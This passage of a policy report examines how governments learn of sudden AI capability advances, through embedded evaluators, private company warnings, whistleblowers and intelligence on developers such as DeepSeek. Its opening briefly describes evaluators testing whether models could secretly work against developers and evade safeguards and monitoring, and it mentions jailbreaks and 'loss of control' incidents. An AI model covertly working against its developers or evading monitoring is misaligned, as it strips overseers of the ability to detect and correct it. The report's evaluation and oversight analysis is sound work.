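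OpenAI announced its first agreements a month later, on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

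California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's Attorney General said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's new assessors will see some of the monitoring records in which such incidents could appear, which is more than outside testers normally get.

The four assessors still have much less access than an OpenAI employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises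 the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

The companies also worried about what evaluators would publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks. One concern was that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. The second would be awkward for METR, which now has agreements with both companies.

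Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Redactions could easily remove what officials need most, because the details that show how far a model has advanced may also help a competitor.

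OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so even with full access, its first group of evaluators would not be looking mainly for new abilities. SecureBio's work at Anthropic may be closer to capability testing, at least in biology. The evaluators' main duty is to publish their findings or inform the company, so officials would read the findings when everyone else does unless somebody contacted them sooner.

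Suppose the engineer in the hospital example worked at OpenAI and mentioned the discovery to one of Apollo's six assessors, who are due to spend four months there. Unless OpenAI had already approved the engineer as a contact, the assessor would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the discovery in any depth. Apollo could publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

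## Private briefings, personal contacts and whistleblowers

A company that finds a dangerous ability can telephone an official the same day, without waiting for an evaluator's report or a legal deadline. In the hospital example, a call on 1 February 2027, the day of the engineer's discovery, would reach officials 88 days before the first summary that the state laws might require. Employees can also contact officials themselves, with or without the company's consent.

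### How a private warning works

No law sets out the steps, so they depend on the company and on whom its staff know. In the hospital example, the engineer would probably tell a manager, the safety team would repeat the test, and lawyers would consider what the company could share. The chief executive or a senior policy official would probably decide whether to call the government.

The person at an AI company who calls the government may once have worked there. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* gives two examples from 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who had led technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, was head of national-security policy at Anthropic. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence and intelligence official, led OpenAI's national-security partnerships. Former officials know which office handles which problem, and serving officials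 are more likely to answer their calls.

The company can describe its finding, demonstrate it or give officials access to the model. A description is quickest, but officials have to take it on trust. A demonstration is more convincing, but the company chooses the task and can rehearse it, so officials may see the one success in fifty attempts. With access, they can test for themselves how often the model fails. A mathematical discovery is different because anyone who has a full explanation of it can use it. If the company gives an official a working method of breaking a code, someone who steals the official's notes can break the code too.

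A call leaves almost no record unless someone takes notes. In June 2026, US officials accused Anthropic of having known that a jailbreak could occur. A dated note of what the company had told them, and whom it had told, would have narrowed the dispute. An official's successor also needs such a note to compare a new warning with the last one.

The Information reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry, which became its o1 reasoning models, to national security officials. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. If the demonstrations took place that summer, as reported, officials had between a few weeks and about three months to prepare before OpenAI released the first version, o1-preview, on 12 September. It is unclear from press coverage whether officials received a measure of the model's ability or only an impression of it.

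### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. The company warned US officials during those weeks but has not said publicly when it first did so.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available for internal use | The company's system card |
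| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says he will label Anthropic a supply chain risk | Official statement |
| Late March | An error in Anthropic's publishing system exposes draft text about the model | Press report |
| End of March | Anthropic is privately warning senior US officials about the model's cyber abilities | Press report |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and says it has been discussing those abilities with US officials | Company statement |
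| April | UK AISI publishes its own test results | Official statement |
| June | The European Commission says Anthropic has offered ENISA access | Official statement |

An Axios report from the end of March shows that the first private warning came no more than about five weeks after internal use began. It could have come much earlier, since Anthropic knew by 24 February that the model was a large advance.

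Washington probably received the private warning at least a week before the announcement. That was enough time to brief senior people, but not to repair old software across the government. The public also got some warning by accident, because the exposed drafts described the model about two weeks before Anthropic meant to.

Allied governments heard at different times. UK AISI must have had the model by April to test it, while the EU's cyber security agency received an offer of access about two months after the announcement. A British official could therefore ask colleagues what the model had done in a test while an official in Brussels still had to rely largely on what Anthropic had published.

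### A warning during a quarrel

The supply chain label came three days after internal use began. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. The NSA, probably the agency best able to judge a new hacking ability, is part of the Defense Department. Anthropic therefore had news for an agency whose parent department was about to bar defence contractors from using Anthropic's products.

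The quarrel did not end contact between Anthropic and the government. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, still had its testing agreement with the company, and Mythos was later used in the joint exercise with intelligence agencies that found vulnerabilities in classified systems. In a large government, a company on bad terms with one office can contact another. Anthropic also had a reason to help, because it wanted to show that it was no threat to national security.

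The quarrel may still have affected what the company said and how soon. A company preparing to sue the Pentagon has reason to have its lawyers check every sentence before sending it to a Pentagon agency. Officials may discount an alarming message from a company they distrust, or suspect the company of exaggerating its own importance to win the dispute. If the timing of the first call became public, it would show whether the quarrel delayed the call.

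### The encryption disclosures of late 2026

In the second case, the companies had made discoveries in mathematics, and officials withheld them from the public. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA, which banks and websites use widely, relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could find them, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other problems. Two of the main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use the mathematics of lattices.

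The public learned of two sets of discoveries in the same week, and many people confused them. Anthropic published one set, about lattices, but the other remains secret.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December | AI companies tell the US government of discoveries that affect cryptography in use | Official statements |
| Before 2 December | The NSA asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research | Press reports |
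| 24 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of rumours that a laboratory can factor large numbers quickly | His blog |
| 28 and 29 November | Claims spread online that a laboratory has broken RSA-2048, and Elon Musk repeats them | Social media |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Company statement |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and three agencies issue a joint statement | Official statements |
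| 2 December | Eight technology companies support the advice | Company statement |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports the NSA's request for a pause | Press report |

Anthropic's lattice research posed no practical danger. An IBM researcher who helped review it said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. Anthropic thus had at least a working answer to the question of how to handle such discoveries, which it had called unsettled in July.

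The secret discoveries appear to be more serious. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the 2 December warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic published, Hindustan Times reports. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to the Financial Times that there was a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. The Financial Times also reported that the discovery had not broken RSA-2048.

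### Two statements on one day

In a statement of its own, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. In a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the three agencies reached this view together with the companies.

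The statements differ in tone but do not contradict each other. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a narrow threat now or a widespread one later. The NSA was also addressing organisations with unusually long-lived secrets. A message they send in 2026 may need to stay secret for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Equipment also lasts a long time. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. A warning in December could therefore still affect what agencies ordered.

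A hospital IT manager who read both statements would have struggled to decide what to do on Thursday morning. The British advice was calmer. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, asked organisations with sensitive data to speed up but told most users to take "a measured approach".

The NSA's technical guidance gives a few clues about the discovery. Matishak and Martin report that the agency tells operators to remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not say that anyone has broken them. It leaves the lattice standards unchanged and offers 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, which suggests that officials do not think RSA has failed at every key size.

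### The request to stop

The press reports go further than the official statements. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, wrote that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) notes that the Financial Times reported the same request and that neither the NSA, OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed or denied it. Lausson's *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (2026) dates the request to the weeks before 3 December. OpenAI had reportedly sealed off its cryptography research from the rest of the company before the request.

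Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA had also spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards itself. If so, it may have known of similar weaknesses before any company contacted it. It would at least have had people and tools ready to check a company's claim, so officials would need less time to understand a warning.

Several facts that would help measure the warning lag are not public. The agencies have not named the companies, the models or the algorithms; Sabin (2026) notes this about the NSA in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*. They also have not said when the first disclosure took place, whether the companies agreed to pause, or what the NSA's own tests found. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, said in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that the companies had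 disclosed responsibly and the government had moved fast. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check how fast the government moved without knowing when the first company contacted it.

### What private warnings do well

Companies and officials like this route because, as both cases show, nobody has to decide whether a qualifying incident has occurred. The state laws probably would not have required an incident report about the code-breaking discoveries, but the companies told the government anyway.

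A private call can also include details that a public report would have to leave out. Once the NSA knew, it could check the discoveries and prepare instructions before attackers knew there was anything to look for. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle were also briefed, according to HeadTopics' account of the Financial Times story. These companies run much of the equipment and software that needs changing. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare brought its own deadline for post-quantum protection forward to 2027.

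The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies some legal protection when they share such news, because it shields them from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. It is better suited to news of a particular software flaw than to a general message that the newest model has become very good at finding flaws. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for a long renewal of the act in October 2025, but thought visible results would encourage companies more than legal protection would. A company is more likely to share information again if it sees officials act on what it shared last time.

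### Discretion and commercial motives

The main weakness of private warnings is that the company decides whether to give them. Two good examples aren't enough to show how often developers stay silent, because there is no record of the warnings they never gave. OpenAI told European officials about the Hugging Face attack but filed no report on the RubyGems episode, which outsiders revealed months later. Even an executive acting in good faith can fail to mention an important finding by misjudging its importance.

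Developers also sell to the governments they warn. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Demonstrating that a model can break into networks warns officials but also advertises the model, so they have to judge how much of the demonstration is salesmanship. It is just as easy to be too skeptical, and an official who dismisses an alarming claim because the company profits from it may miss a real jump in capability. Access to the model is therefore much more useful to officials than a persuasive briefing.

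A company may also stay quiet for commercial reasons. If it expects officials to restrict a model it is about to sell, it may wait for one more test before telling them, despite the Super Intelligence Force's threat of export controls.

The NSA has some reason to keep a developer's discovery secret, because it both makes and breaks codes, and a weakness that endangers American secrets may also help it read foreign ones. In December it told the public to upgrade, which is evidence against such secrecy in this case. But if the companies accepted the reported terms, the agency would learn of later discoveries first and have a large say in who else was told. If a developer told both the NSA and CISA, whose main job is defence, it would be harder for either agency to withhold the news.

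### Rumours in place of news

Secrets of this kind are hard to keep among mathematicians. Aaronson, who directs a quantum research centre at the University of Texas, wrote on 24 November that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had bombshells for cryptography. He did not know how much to believe the rumour about factoring, and he later struck the comment out. An app developer claimed four days later that a laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. According to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, people also noticed that an organiser of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology workshop had retitled a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion".

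The public therefore heard an exaggerated version eight days before the official one. The evidence for the exaggerated version was weak. An Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, but the work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips and produced no faster method. The laboratories said nothing to correct the rumours until Anthropic published. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, blamed this silence for turning the affair into "a clown show", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports.

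A short statement that RSA-2048 was intact might have calmed people without helping an attacker much. But a laboratory that denies one rumour will face questions about the next, and its first refusal to answer will look like confirmation.

### Contacts who leave and governments left out

Personal contacts last only as long as the people stay. The NSA cut about 2,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il's summary of reporting by the American outlet *Defense One*. In a memo that year, quoted in TechTarget's *News brief*, CISA's acting director wrote that the vacancy rate was about 40% in key areas of the agency's work. CAISI had several heads in 2026. Suppose the hospital company's policy chief has spent two years getting to know one cyber specialist at CISA, who then takes a private job. The call of 1 February goes to a general mailbox or to someone who has never heard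 of the company, and finding the right person may take up the time saved by phoning. A published address that somebody always monitors would prevent this, and would help small developers that never had a contact.

Some friendly governments also learn more than others. While the rumours spread, Germany's cyber security agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA. This suggests that the agency had no ready answer, though it doesn't prove that Washington had told Berlin nothing. By the first days of December, Whitehouse, in London, knew enough to call the secret discovery valid.

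Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but Germany does not. In June, the partners' cyber agencies had already jointly warned that frontier models would transform hacking and defence within months, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). A government outside the partnership usually needs its own contact at the developer, which is hard to get if the company has no office and few customers in that country. Yet German hospitals use much of the same software and encryption as American ones.

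### Employees who go outside the company

An employee can give a warning that the company has decided not to give. The risk to the employee depends largely on what the law protects. California's SB 53 protects a fairly small group, the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the act. They are also protected if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

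Because the law protects reports to federal authorities, a safety researcher in San Francisco could go directly to CAISI without waiting for a state office to forward the message. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists in the same way. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

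Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. This could bring a finding to their attention even if a manager had ignored it, although a quarter is a long time to wait for news of a sudden jump.

The engineer who found the way into hospital software might have no protection under SB 53, because checking network code isn't managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague on the safety team would qualify but would still need reason to believe that the danger met the law's definition of catastrophic. An attack that needs a person to direct each step probably doesn't meet it. California's general whistleblower law covers many more employees, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and the company broke no law when its model answered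 the engineer's question.

Similarly, no federal statute specifically protects employees who report a dangerous but lawful AI ability. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It now applies to Anthropic, which CBS News says recently went public, but a new hacking ability involves fraud only if the company has misled investors about it.

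The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if no other law had been broken. A report in the hospital case would fit that description if managers knew of the ability and did nothing. It would fit less well on the first day, before managers had had time to respond.

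Employees have so far revealed more about companies' conduct than about their models' abilities. In May 2024 reporters revealed that former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

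In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, citing people who knew about the incident. Executives had told staff in April 2023 but had not told the FBI. Hundreds of people could have passed the news on, but it took more than a year to become public.

These disclosures made it easier for later employees to speak out and helped build support for laws like SB 53. As far as is publicly known, no government first learned of a capability jump from one of them. A confidential tip that worked might never become public, so the public record probably understates what employees have done. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined information about reports from protected employees, which should at least show whether anyone uses the channel.

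The more dangerous a discovery seems, the fewer employees are likely to know about it. If OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their cryptography research into small teams that work with the NSA, perhaps only a dozen people at each company could now report a new result that their managers had withheld. If the government classified the work, those people could lawfully disclose it only to cleared recipients, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress.

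## Intelligence on foreign developers and the DeepSeek-R1 surprise

If the engineer in the hospital example worked for a company in Hangzhou, probably nobody there would alert the US government. The company would have no testing agreement with CAISI, and an employee who told American officials about the model could face prosecution in China. American officials would have to rely on what the company published, physical signs of its work, and spying.

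### What an agency can observe

Most physical signs concern inputs. Satellite images show the size of a data centre, its cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors show whether it is giving off heat. An analyst can estimate the number of chips from the power supply. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. The analyst still would not know whether the chips are H100s, or whether they are training a model or serving customers.

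Job advertisements show which specialists a company wants, and a well-known researcher who stops publishing may have moved to secret work. Barnett points out that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Observers could infer from their absence that a programme exists, but not what it has achieved.

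To learn what a model can do, an agency must test it or get results from someone who has. Models with released weights are the simplest to test, because anyone can download them. The agency could also test a stolen copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Intercepted messages and human sources can also reveal test results, but the agency must have access to the right person and recognise the important message among many unimportant ones.

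IFP recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, company executives, research leads, the companies' computer systems, their IT suppliers and chip makers. The regulators may be the least useful of these for early warning of a cyber capability, because the safety filings that Chinese companies submit to them mainly concern forbidden content.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
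|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Ability, through testing | The developer decides when to release them, if ever |
| A closed model offered over the internet | Ability, through testing | The company can see the questions and block the user |
| Papers and announcements | Claimed ability, and often inputs | The developer chooses what to publish |
| Intercepted communications | Ability or inputs | Analysts must find and understand the right message |
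| Human sources | Ability or inputs | They are few, and may misunderstand or exaggerate |
| Hiring | Inputs | It shows intentions better than results |
| Chip sales and smuggling inquiries | Inputs | The buyer may not be the user |
| Satellite images and power use | Inputs | They do not show what the chips are computing |

### DeepSeek's models up to January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 surprised many US officials and investors in January 2025, although its developer had already published much of the evidence of its progress. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022.

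| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | DeepSeek releases its first coding model | The company can train useful models |
| May 2024 | It releases V2 and charges very little for its use | It can run a large model cheaply |
| 20 November 2024 | It opens R1-Lite-Preview to the public | It has a reasoning model, with claimed mathematics scores near those of OpenAI's o1-preview |
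| 26 December 2024 | It releases V3 with a technical paper | Its base model is close to leading American ones, and the paper gives chips, hours and cost |
| 20 January 2025 | It releases R1, with weights and a paper | Its reasoning model is close to o1, and others can study the method |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall by about 17% | Nothing new about the model |

R1 was a jump only relative to what many people expected of a Chinese company. It did not advance the frontier, because OpenAI had released the full version of o1 on 5 December. DeepSeek trained R1 from its V3 model using reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check.

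Much of the alarm was about cost. In the V3 paper, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips, but many readers took it for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI.

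An analyst could have checked the hours on the day the paper came out. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as the earlier count of its parameters and data showed, so each chip did

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second

That is about a third of the chip's usual top speed, which is ordinary for a large run, so the stated hours were believable. The calculation could not show how many other chips DeepSeek owned.

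The step from V3 to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, cost far less. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* that it had spent $294,000 on this step, using 512 H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on all 512 chips. The chips would probably have drawn less than a megawatt in total, so an agency watching for large data centres could easily have missed the run.

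### Who had noticed

Some American officials had been following the company for more than a year. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told *The Ezra Klein Show* in March 2025 that the White House had watched DeepSeek since about November 2023, when its first coding model appeared. Specialists outside government had also noticed the company. In November 2024, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of a Chinese interview from that year in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his problem was getting advanced chips, not money.

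Dario Amodei wrote at the end of January, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had noticed it a month earlier. He judged that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down the surprise, but anyone could check the dates and test V3.

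Most of the officials who spoke after the market fell had just taken office. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. His press secretary said the National Security Council was looking into the implications. Howard Lutnick, then the Commerce Secretary nominee, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the chip controls. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. None of these statements shows whether an intelligence agency had warned the officials beforehand.

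### Collection, analysis or attention

Evidence that DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model became public 68 days before the market fell, when the company released a preview. Alibaba released its own reasoning model about a week later, so DeepSeek was not an isolated case. Once V3 appeared, an analyst could have concluded from it and the preview that a better reasoning model was coming soon, and would have had 25 days to write a warning before R1 came out on inauguration day. On this reading, agencies could have seen R1 coming without secret collection, if someone had put the two public releases together and a senior official had been willing to read the result between Christmas and the inauguration.

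Those who blame intelligence collection can point to the uncertainty over how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s to train V3. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on 23 January that he understood the company had about 50,000 H100s, but he offered no proof. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated a similar total, spread over several types of chip. Both figures could be right, because the smaller one covers a single training run and the larger one covers the company's whole stock. If US officials had a reliable count, they did not use it to settle the argument in public. Without one, they could not tell whether the export controls had failed or DeepSeek had done well with limited hardware.

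The two readings apply to different questions. The public evidence of R1's ability was good enough that a failure of collection is hard to believe, and Buchanan's account suggests that the gap was in analysis or attention. Collection on DeepSeek's inputs looks weak. Without the classified reports, outsiders cannot tell whether analysts missed R1 or forecast it while their readers were busy with the change of administration. Nvidia's fall in share price does not help settle this, because it reflects what investors had failed to expect.

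### Testing Chinese models since R1

CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, a later version of R1 and the newer V3.1 with American models on 19 benchmarks, and found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and much easier to hijack or jailbreak. The report came 253 days after R1's release but only about six weeks after V3.1's. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the best American ones.

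Such tests can estimate how many months one developer is behind another. Testers take the new model's score and look up when a leading model first reached it. If a Chinese model released in October matches the score of an American model released in March, the lag is seven months. The result depends on the test, because a company can look closer than it is by training towards public benchmarks or distilling a rival's answers. The lag is also measured between release dates, and developers may have had the abilities months before release.

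IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models lag the frontier by around eight months. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counted from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the two estimates would put a comparable model somewhere between early August and early December. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy one widely by the end of 2026. Defenders can treat such estimates as a deadline, and analysts can compare them with the next release. A Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview in May, for example, would clearly have been a capability jump.

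Now that CAISI no longer publishes its research, other governments depend more on UK AISI for such estimates.

### What the agencies have orders to look for

In October 2024 President Biden told the National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence to review the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days. The deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after R1's release. The review was meant to improve the detection of foreign threats to American AI and chip companies, mainly theft and espionage. An agency could detect these threats well and still know little about what Chinese models could do.

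The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. How much of this they have done is secret, but IFP still saw large gaps in August 2026.

IFP wants the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to form a joint team on Chinese technology, working in one place under common leadership. Analysts from these and other agencies would see all the raw intercepts and reports from human sources on the subject, and would write "indications and warning" analysis, which tracks agreed signs of approaching danger. The agencies would also hire outside AI specialists to help interpret the material.

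The proposal fits the R1 case fairly well, because it would put someone who understands reinforcement learning beside someone who reads the intercepts. In the Hangzhou version of the hospital example, an intercepted message might contain only the name of a network product and a success rate. A China specialist could overlook it, while a cyber specialist would immediately see that it was urgent. But every extra reader of raw intelligence increases the risk to the source, and an agency might reasonably resist giving several hundred people access to its best material.

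### A model that stays inside the company

DeepSeek was easy for analysts to assess because it published so much. If it had kept R1 for its own use, analysts would have had no weights to test or paper to read, and the short reinforcement learning run would hardly have shown up in its power use. Outsiders would have known about V3 and the preview, but would have had to guess what DeepSeek had done beyond them.

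Chinese developers do not release the weights of every model. Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, though customers could use the model over the internet. A foreign agency can test a model this way under a false name, but it cannot remove the safeguards and has to assume that the company reads its questions.

A secret state programme would be harder still to follow. Barnett notes that governments may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified research. A developer could also spread its training over many small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for unusual flows of data between the sites, though a competent adversary might hide them. After training, a foreign intelligence service could run a new hacking model in a single room, since by Barnett's account a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

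### Megaspeed and the chip count

Analysts have little direct evidence about closed models, so they rely more on chip counts, which are wrong when chips are diverted. Since 2024 the US Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation.

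Even an open inquiry did not make the count reliable. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship. Tom's Hardware also mentions an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against it or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

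The possible error is large. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $2 billion buys 50,000 chips. If they are H100s running at 40% utilisation, they can do 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. If the chips were in China and an analyst counted them in Malaysia, the analyst would miss enough Chinese computing power for six such training runs a year. If the claim is false, an analyst who moved them to the Chinese total might warn of a model that Chinese developers lacked the chips to build.

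The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. These prosecutions show that smuggling happens on a large scale, but they do not show the size of the remaining error, because it is unknown how many smugglers have not been caught.

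Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. In a letter of 15 November quoted by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The remote-access rule of 16 November is meant to close this route. Its threshold for a data centre's capacity is about 760 H100s, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in US export rules. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions, which should at least give officials a better record of where the chips are.

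Low sales figures are just as hard to interpret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can get with a licence, because China was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought that industry was probably many years behind. But orders could also be low because buyers were getting better chips through a third country, and American sales records do not cover Chinese-made chips.

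### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

China could also tell the United States that something had gone wrong, and in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a way to do so. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it. Presidents Trump and Xi accepted it at their summit later that week.

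The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council said the same channel was for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both also described a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

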